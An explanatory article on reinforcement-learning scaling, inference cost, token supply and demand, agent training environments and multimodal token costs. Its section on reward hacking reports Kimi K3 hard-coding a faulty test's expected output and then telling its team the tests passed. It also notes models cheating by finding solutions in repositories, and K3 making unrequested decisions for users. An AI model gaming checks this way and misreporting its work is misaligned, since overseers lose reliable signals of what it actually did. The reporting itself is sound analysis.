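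These results confirm Ord's premise that RL supplies very little information, but they weaken the conclusion people tend to draw from it, because a model can improve a great deal with very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post written partly in reply to Ord, attributes this to what the information is about. Nearly all of what pretraining supplies concerns the wording of text, and only a small part bears on whether a given task succeeds, while an RL score concerns only success. The post points out that RL often brings strong gains within ten steps, which pretraining never does. It also notes that supervised training on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though it provides a signal on every token. Since the text is the same, the difference must lie in the training objective.

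The explanation is plausible but not settled. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model trained with a short RL stage, still calls the efficiency of RL an open problem.

Ord's figures also don't by themselves show that progress will slow. If RL were always 30,000 times less efficient, its curve would start further to the right on a logarithmic chart but could rise just as steeply. Returns would get worse over time only if the disadvantage grew. It grows when harder tasks need longer rollouts, because each score then takes more tokens, and developers are now training on longer tasks. Scoring intermediate steps would counteract this. The argument is therefore strongest for long agent tasks that end in a single pass or fail, and weaker for the mathematics problems in the published experiments.

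### What the model brings from pretraining

A small amount of information can improve a model a lot only if the model is already close to being able to do the task. A model that never succeeds gets no useful scores, so nobody uses RL to teach a language model English. The reply to Ord describes how developers prepare a model for RL with "mid-training", an extra stage of next-token prediction on examples that resemble the later RL tasks.

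Shen and colleagues measured how much the results of RL depend on the model it starts from. Varying pretraining and RL together takes too much computing power with large language models, so they trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess instead. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then practised writing out lines of play, and finally did RL on chess puzzles. A model got credit for a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

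The loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. When total compute was small, using almost all of it for pretraining worked best. As total compute grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter chess model. Those percentages come from tiny models and don't show how frontier developers should divide their compute, but they suggest that the two kinds of training complement each other.

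It is harder to tell whether RL teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. A common test gives a model many tries at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any try succeeds. If RL only made existing skills more reliable, the original model should catch up once it had enough tries. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that in mathematics, models trained with RL usually solved more problems than the original models on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

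The written solutions changed in a similar way. Over 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet about 13% of the new answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen is a small sample, so those strategies may have been rare rather than absent before training. In the chess experiments, RL made the model often choose some good moves that it had almost never chosen before on hard puzzles, but it also reinforced some bad ones. Whether a solution was rare or absent before training may not matter much to a user, because a solution that a model finds once in a thousand tries is of little practical use until training makes it likely.

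Ord expects RL to improve models less broadly than pretraining did. Pretraining improved them on thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, while RL may mostly improve the tasks that developers choose. The evidence so far is mixed. In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but the same problems changed the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tests. Adding programming problems improved programming but did not help on every test. Progress on WeirdML, a benchmark that recent RL has not targeted, did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. To get broad gains from RL, developers will probably need a broad range of tasks as well as more compute.

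RL also leads models to write longer answers, so part of the gain from training depends on using more compute each time someone uses the model. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more thinking per answer, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on RL scaling as limited.

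## How much of the gain comes from letting models think longer in use?

People can get better answers from a trained model by spending more compute on each answer, which researchers call inference scaling. The simplest way is to let the model write more reasoning before it answers. Ten times as much reasoning takes at least ten times as much compute.

Another way is to let the model try the same problem many times, which makes at least one success more likely, as in RL. This helps only if the right attempt can be identified. For code, a set of tests can do this. For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, the software can take the most common answer, which works only if the model gets the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

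Agents can also spend compute on tool calls. An agent with a larger budget can open more files, run more tests and try more fixes. Each tool's output goes back into the model's context, so an agent usually takes in far more text than it writes.

### Ord's reading of the o1 charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plots the score against the amount of RL, and the other against the compute o1 used per answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover roughly a hundredfold range.

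In Ord's comparison, using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the gain from RL as half the gain from inference, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times more RL.

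The 10,000 is a round number. A slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase gives a factor of about 4,300, and a slope of 20 points would give only 1,000, so small errors in reading the chart change the answer a lot. But a later OpenAI chart supports Ord's version. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training across o1 and its successor, o3.

Ord also compared finished models and found that o3, which had about ten times as much RL compute as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores. This fits the rule. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of programming and science, but this is weaker evidence because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and could only note that another tenfold increase would fit. New models may also have improved for reasons other than RL.

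Ord concludes that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. His example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long as its predecessor's. The predecessor scored only slightly below Sonnet 3.7's trend line of score against reasoning length, so reinforcement learning added little at a fixed length. If scores rise with reasoning length at the rate they did for o1, thinking 30 times as long adds about 44 percentage points.

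How much of the gain comes from longer thinking rather than RL depends on what one credits to RL. The large gain from longer thinking also required RL, because the older model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively.

Whether the gain comes from training or from longer thinking affects how much each answer costs. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while 30 times more reasoning makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over more users, but it pays for thinking on every question, so the total rises with use. If most of the gain comes from longer thinking, much of the cost of better AI moves from training to use.

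RL has so far improved models for little extra compute because it started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, a developer that raises RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases its total training compute by only 9% and gets the same benefit as it would from tripling the length of every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a level that xAI suggested it had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

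In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL that takes little compute. After that, longer thinking would be the main way to turn more compute into better results. Ord also estimated that it would take a million times more RL compute to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. This is the least reliable of the estimates, since it multiplies one rough exchange rate by another.

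### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, more inference often seems to be a better use of compute than more RL. But the group thought Ord had underestimated the returns to RL and overestimated how long the extra cost per answer would last.

On the first point, Epoch AI objected that the o1 charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers matter less, because Ord had found a version of the charts that shows the relative scale. A better objection is that o1 and o3 came early, when RL was a small part of the training cost and OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a newer RL recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as the widely used GRPO method. If OpenAI doubled o1's gain per tenfold increase in RL compute,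 RL would do about as well as inference on Ord's comparison, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100. The experiments show that the recipe makes a large difference, but they used far less compute than o1 did, so they can't show that OpenAI has achieved that doubling.

Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of thinking, and these gains cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference. Developers have put much of their recent effort into extending RL to new subjects, which a chart of mathematics scores would not show.

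Progress has not slowed since Ord's forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. The index sets the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so the gain is about 19 points a year, up from 14 in the earlier trend for reasoning models. Ord could still be right about the exchange rate, because the index doesn't separate the effects of pretraining, RL and longer answers.

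### The falling price of a fixed ability

Epoch AI also argued that the cost of running a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation), or teach models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better serving software and newer chips also lower the cost of each token.

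One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the total cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. At the upper end, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

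By the same estimate, an answer 100 times too expensive today would become affordable in two to three years. The burden Ord describes would then fall mostly on people who want new abilities as soon as they exist. Epoch AI warns that prices might start falling more slowly, since very small models may never be good general agents. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so prices based on benchmarks may exaggerate the savings.

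In a newer study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that prices fell even faster. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year on average. The rate was 75-fold a year when a score was first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, they estimate that a score of 75% cost $0.30 per question with o3 and about $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later.

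Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop in price comes from shrinking profit margins, and the compute needed per answer falls more slowly than the price.

Customers may not see savings on this scale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. Token prices for a given quality roughly halved each year, a much slower decline than 13-fold. One reason for the gap is that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the prices that many providers charge. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased tokens per task faster than token prices fell.

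Zhu's index also depends on which benchmarks are used. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but shifted the estimated annual price change by a factor of about 1.6. It seems safe to conclude that the cost of a fixed level of ability is falling quickly, but not that the average bill is falling quickly too.

### How many tokens can the world's chips write?

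If models think longer and more people use them, the world needs more chips just to run them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much output the existing chips could produce. It assumed that every NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 worked in a rack of 72 and ran Kimi K2.6, a later version of Kimi K2 with the same number of parameters. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

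A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results in the KV cache. In the second, called decoding, they write the output one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory. Each stage takes as long as its calculations or its memory transfers, whichever take longer.

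Suppose one GB200 rack serves 100 users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. At the hardware's theoretical speed, processing the 800,000 input tokens takes about 100 milliseconds of calculation and only 1 millisecond of memory transfers, so calculation determines how long this step takes.

When the model writes its output, the limit is memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can move data to and from memory) rather than calculation speed. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to fetch them once for each of the 1,000 tokens in a user's answer, which takes about 870 milliseconds. Fetching the stored results adds another 50 milliseconds, while the calculations take no more than 50 milliseconds in total. Writing the 100,000 output tokens takes about nine times as long as reading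 the 800,000 input tokens.

Operators have ways to waste less of this time. One fetch of the parameters serves every user in the rack, so adding users costs little at first. While the rack is waiting for memory, it can also use its idle calculating power to process the next group's input. With both methods, the time for a round with B users is:

time in milliseconds ≈ max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

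The first term is calculation and the second is memory transfers. They are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that point, more users make everyone's answers slower without increasing the rack's total output. Many operators probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies output by 1.6 to 2.

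Real racks are slower than theory predicts. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak calculation speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The estimates in the middle column below apply these results to all 3.4 million chips, for requests with 1,000 tokens of output. The last column adds the input tokens that the chips would have to process at that rate.

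| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the output by a factor of 40. Between 8,000 and 25,000 tokens, the main reason is that the chips process more input for each token they generate. At 128,000 tokens, they also process fewer tokens overall, because attention takes more calculation and the stored results take longer to fetch.

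Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long-context agent work now makes up most of the traffic on production systems. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a hardware test that replays real Claude Code sessions, with a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request.

Epoch AI's estimate treats every request as new text, but an agent mostly resends the same context with a little added. In an example from SemiAnalysis, the rack already had stored results for 234,900 tokens and had to process only 1,600 new ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a similar test, follows the same pattern. Reusing stored results avoids most of the calculation for the input, so the figure of 0.5 billion is probably too low for coding agents. However, the chips still have to fetch those results from memory for every token they write.

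### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI had to estimate demand from indirect evidence. The research group Exponential View put world demand at about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. Even if all of those were output tokens, the chips could generate them with inputs of 8,000 or 25,000 tokens, but not 128,000.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at large technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, roughly 14 million programmers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the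 chips could supply with the longest inputs.

Growth rates suggest that demand for tokens will outpace supply. Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and input length. Token use had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers in Exponential View's count. After two years at these rates, supply would be about 12 times larger and demand 100 times larger.

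Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reported faster growth in supply. The world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total speed at 8-bit calculations had grown only 2.6-fold.

This figure differs from the 3.4 in the May estimate mainly because it measures something else. Epoch AI's May model has calculation speed growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth growing 4.1-fold, and assumes that the slower of the two determines the long-run growth rate. The November figure uses an index that compares chips on calculation speed, memory and the connections between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Generating tokens depends heavily on memory, so a new chip can produce many more of them even if it calculates only a little faster. Capacity to run agents per unit of calculation speed rose about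 1.8-fold (4.6 divided by 2.6).

The two figures also cover different periods. The May figure is close to the long-run growth in total computing capacity, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes 2023, when the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the growth in quarterly additions since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. The 4.6 figure covers a single year, and that pace may not last.

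Even 4.6-fold growth is less than half the estimated growth in demand, but the demand figure is less certain. It counts tokens from both small and large models, and falling prices encourage people to use more tokens. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found much faster growth among OpenAI's researchers, but they are unusually heavy users. Monthly doubling would also mean a 4,000-fold increase if it lasted a year.

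People may also run out of work to give agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the compute produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones. They leave open whether there is enough work for that many.

If demand exceeds supply, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. By May 2026, Anthropic had already reduced quotas at peak hours. Developers need many of the same chips for training and research, so the capacity available to users is smaller than these estimates.

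## What does training a model to act as an agent add?

Developers also train agents with reinforcement learning (RL). An agent uses tools to attempt a task, so someone has to build an environment for it to work in. The environment includes the task and the check that scores the result.

### Fixing a bug, from start to finish

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, give bug fixing as an example. The environment contains a real program's code from a point when some of its tests failed, and the model has to make them pass.

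The training software first starts a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, from a stored disk image that contains the code and everything needed to run it. The model gets a description of the bug and a list of tools. Two tools can be enough. In the coding tests reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its latest models, agents had one tool for running commands and one for editing files.

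The model writes some reasoning and then a command, perhaps to search the code for a function's name. The sandbox runs the command, the software adds the output to the model's context, and the model writes its next step. This loop can continue for a long time. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex might respond to one request by inspecting source code, searching the deployment history, reading incident reports, editing a file and running tests, and each step can require another run of the model.

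When the model stops, the software runs the program's tests. The attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. The software then compares several attempts at the same bug and updates the model much as it would when training on mathematics problems.

### Long and uneven attempts

Training a model on mathematics problems mostly takes AI chips, because checking an answer takes almost no computing power. Training an agent also takes ordinary processors to run its sandbox. A sandbox can spend up to about 98% of its life waiting for the model, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of Moonshot AI's technical report on its July 2026 model. Moonshot therefore pauses each sandbox while the model is thinking, so that it uses no processor time or memory. Saving the sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds, and resuming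 it takes 49.

The sandboxes also have to withstand what agents do in them. Moonshot first used containers, which use few resources because they share the host computer's operating system, but agents' aggressive actions crashed or froze that system. It then switched to small virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

Attempts also differ greatly in length. Suppose most attempts in a batch take ten minutes and one takes an hour. If the developer waits for the last one, most of the chips are idle for 50 minutes. Moonshot pauses the unfinished attempts once a set fraction has finished, and resumes them in the next round. The first part of those attempts therefore comes from an older version of the model, which makes the adjustment less accurate, so Moonshot had to add a correction.

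Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would teach the model to write less. Short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption, so they would make up too much of the training data. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped, even after a hardware failure.

The model may get only one score after all this work. Epoch AI's extreme example is choosing research directions, where it can take months to find out whether a choice was good. Each attempt is long, and the developer also needs more attempts to have a reasonable chance of seeing a success.

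Developers could also score intermediate steps, but it can be hard to tell what a correct step looks like, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) note in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dividing the work is another way to save time, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of computing. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a Moonshot model that splits a complex task into parts and runs them at the same time.

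### Where environments come from

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but nobody has a comparable supply of tasks that come with a way to check the result. Programming comes closest, because public code repositories record both bugs and their fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe how a project called SWE-rebench turned these records into tasks. It began with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 repositories and kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program. Software ran the tests before and after the human fix, and kept the task only if the fix made every failing test pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 proposed changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, the predecessor of V4.

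Developers can get more tasks from the same code by adding bugs. A model can introduce a subtle error into a working function, or a script can delete a loop. The task is usable if at least one test then fails.

Office work usually has no such records, so companies build copies of the software. Barber and Denain's examples include clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal used in finance. In the Excel clone, a task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the software would compare the result with a reference solution. One clone can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one task.

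By January 2026, more than 35 startups were selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor had also entered the market, and AI developers were building more of their own. These were the prices that Barber and Denain and Kourabi and Patel reported:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
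| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Mechanize, which sells these tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute per task during RL, more than most tasks cost to buy. If the task is faulty, that money is largely wasted. Spending on environments is still small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

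Good tasks take more than money to produce. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easy to hire but had trouble managing them and checking their work, including checking whether contractors had simply used a language model. One researcher complained that many copies of websites were hastily generated with AI and too buggy to be useful.

The tasks also can't be too easy or too hard for the model. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some harder tasks that would become solvable as the model improved, and dropping tasks once the rate reached around 70%.

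### Passing the test without doing the work

The interviewees' greatest concern was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. In a bug-fixing environment, the model might look up the solution online, or find it in the repository itself if whoever built the environment forgot to remove the later commits. RL rewards such an attempt as much as an honest one, so the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

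*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an example from outside training, a session in which one of the tests given to Kimi K3 was wrong. K3 wrote a working solution, then added a line before it that returned 9 only for the faulty test's input, and told its team that the tests passed.

Moonshot had tried to prevent this kind of behaviour. When K3 trained on speeding up code for AI chips, the scoring penalised known tricks, such as saving the answers for repeated inputs or calculating with less precise numbers. In web development, a project scored zero if it didn't build or if the model faked the result. But such rules cover only the tricks someone has thought of. Barber and Denain report that models had become better at not cheating over the previous year, though preventing cheating was still a top priority and took many rounds of revision.

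### How Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their agents

The technical reports on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe similar methods:

| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active) | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) |
| Context length during pretraining | 8,000 to 1 million tokens, in four stages | 4,000, then 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million tokens |
| Specialist models | 9 | more than 10 |
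| Sandboxes | 51.2 million in total, from 1.5 million disk images | hundreds of thousands at once |

The context stages for K3 come from *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on Moonshot's report. The sandbox figures aren't comparable, because Moonshot counted every sandbox it created in training and evaluation, while DeepSeek gave the number that one cluster can run at once. Smaller projects also need many sandboxes. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, mentions tens of thousands at once.

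Both companies trained specialist models first, instead of training the final model directly on all the tasks. Moonshot used RL to make nine, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. To control effort, it set a token budget for each problem and gave a score of −1 to any attempt that went over it. DeepSeek trained a specialist for each field using the GRPO method, and varied the length penalties and context lengths to get different levels of effort.

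Both companies then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, attempts a task, and the specialist for that field acts as its teacher. The software compares the probabilities the two models gave each token in the attempt. In Moonshot's version, a token earns a reward if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and a penalty if the teacher's probability was lower. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Long attempts with a single score are still needed, but mainly to train the specialists.

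Moonshot also varied the software that connects the model to its tools, including setups modelled on Claude Code and Codex, so that K3 did not learn to work with only one. Moonshot used contexts of up to a million tokens in RL, and ran each of these experiments on no more than a few hundred chips. DeepSeek has not published how many steps its training attempts typically take, but its coding tests, which allow up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context, give an idea of the scale.

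### Why long contexts are expensive

An agent's context grows with every step, because the agent has to keep track of which files it has read and what it has tried. In a typical coding request to K3 at its longest setting, this history takes up 400,000 tokens. DeepSeek's previous model discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, and then had to work out the state of the problem again. V4 keeps all of its reasoning when using tools, which makes the context even longer.

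In ordinary attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model compares a new token's query with every earlier token's key to calculate how relevant each earlier token is. It then uses the results as weights to add up the values, which hold the information passed on to the new token. The millionth token therefore takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons as the thousandth. A context of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in total, so one that is ten times as long takes about 100 times as many. The model also has to keep the keys and values in memory.

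Linear attention avoids this growth by using the comparisons directly as weights, which allows the model to add things up in a different order:

Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀ (Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ)

Here q is the new token's query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. The part in brackets on the right doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep it as a single table and update it with each new token. In K3 the table has 128 × 128 numbers for each of the parallel units in a layer, however long the context is. Ordinary attention can't use such a table, because it rescales the weights in a way that depends on the query and all the keys together.

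A table of fixed size can't hold a million tokens exactly, so K3 fades and overwrites old entries. It keeps ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 layers to retrieve exact details. At the memory use per token given in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a million-token context takes about 28 gigabytes, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used ordinary attention. The computation needed to compare tokens falls by a similar factor, but it still grows with the square of the context length.

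OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their designs, but the delay before a model's first word gives a clue. In September 2026, Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models, with reasoning turned off, and fitted this curve to the delays:

delay = α + βx + γx²

The variable x is the prompt length and γ measures how much the curve bends upwards. Both GPT models had a clear bend, while the Claude models were close to a straight line. The table gives the extra delay from adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt of a given length:

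| Model | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 s | 0.22 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.14 s | 0.32 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

At the lengths people can use today, the GPT models are no slower. By the fitted curves, a prompt of 850,000 tokens takes 18 seconds with Sol and 20 with Opus 5, and about 11 with either Terra or Sonnet 5. The difference would matter mainly for contexts of several million tokens, which none of these models accepts.

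The result for Sonnet 5 is the clearest. The measurements for Opus 5 were too noisy to rule out a bend as strong as Terra's. Delays also include time spent queueing, but three ways of allowing for this gave similar curves. The bend was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI may since have changed its approach.

Long contexts make an agent expensive to run even when the price per token is constant, because the agent rereads its context at every step and each reread is billed. At Anthropic's prices for Opus 5, a step that rereads 100,000 stored tokens, takes in 1,000 new ones and writes 1,000 costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 stored tokens, the same step costs 48 cents, so 100 such steps would cost $48 instead of $8.

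The alternative is compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Codex does this by default before the context reaches 272,000 tokens, the length above which OpenAI charges double for input. Compaction may not reduce performance much. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2% with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with the full million-token context. Other kinds of work may depend more on details that a summary would leave out.

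### Do the skills carry over to open-ended work?

Most of these training tasks have a result that a program can check, but much of the work people want from agents does not. If skills learned on the training tasks carry over to that work, developers can keep scaling up the tasks that are easiest to score.

There are some signs that skills learned in agent training carry over to new tasks. In the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot credits RL across its three fields with helping the model combine skills in new ways. K3 also does well on GDPval-AA, a test based on professional work such as reports and presentations. The launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), gives it a rating of 1,668, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,600 but below GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. DeepSeek makes a similar argument from V4-Pro's score of 73.6% on MCPAtlas, a test that uses a wide range of outside tools. Claude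 Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. V4-Pro's score is better evidence that it can use new tools than that it can handle open-ended work.

The evidence from OpenAI's models covers a longer period. Kourabi and Patel believe that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If they are right, later training must have produced most of the improvement. On the original GDPval, experts judged GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's 71% of the time. But OpenAI was buying training tasks in many fields, and Moonshot's "general" field presumably included office work. The high scores may therefore come from practice on similar tasks rather than skills carried over from code and mathematics.

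One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, who runs a company that makes training environments, said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them carries over less well to other abilities. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model that led other open models on one test of tool use but was weaker on WildClawBench, a set of open-ended tasks. Still, it was not far behind the best open model there and did better than GPT-5.6 Luna.

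*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* reports a more informative failure in a simulated laboratory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its high effort setting, had to plan an experiment and answer its colleagues' questions, and it did both well. But in all three runs it never opened an email from the buildings department, and so missed that a freezer alarm would sound only inside the building, which would be empty over a long weekend. Nobody had asked the model to look for hazards, and a grader who checked only the experiment plan would have given it full marks.

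Unwanted habits can carry over from training too. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and attributes this to the model's training on long, difficult tasks. Many training environments have no user to ask, so guessing and carrying on is probably the best way to score well.

Developers also train models directly on tasks without a simple check, rather than relying only on carry-over. For these tasks, DeepSeek has a model score each attempt against a rubric, a written list of what a good result should contain. Moonshot did something similar earlier for *Kimi K2*, with simulated tools in hundreds of fields. DeepSeek uses the model being trained as its own judge and also trains its judging with RL, which the company says requires only a small amount of human grading. This extends RL to many more kinds of work, but the scores are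 only as reliable as the judge. A model can learn to write whatever the judge gives high scores, just as it can learn to satisfy a faulty test.

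## What do images, sound and video add to the cost and to the supply of data?

An agent that works through a web browser reads the screen as a series of images, and users may also give a model photographs, recordings or video. Images, sound and video take many more tokens than the words that go with them, which makes training and use more expensive. They could also supply training data if developers run short of text.

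### How an image becomes tokens

The software first cuts an image into square patches. If the image is 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and each patch is 16 pixels wide, this gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its 256 pixels. A table of parameters converts this list into one the same length as the list the model uses for a text token. To save compute, developers often merge each block of four neighbouring patches into one token, which leaves 1,024 tokens. The software processes sound in a similar way, using short slices of a recording instead of patches.

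An image token passes through the same layers as a text token, so the rule of 6 operations per active parameter applies to it too. Training on the image therefore takes as much computation as training on about 730 words of text. A minute of video at one frame per second comes to about 61,000 tokens, while the words spoken in it come to about 200 tokens. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, an H100 at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier would take about 30 seconds to train on the frames and a tenth of a second to train on the words.

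Video also fills the context quickly. At this rate, a context of a million tokens holds only 16 minutes.

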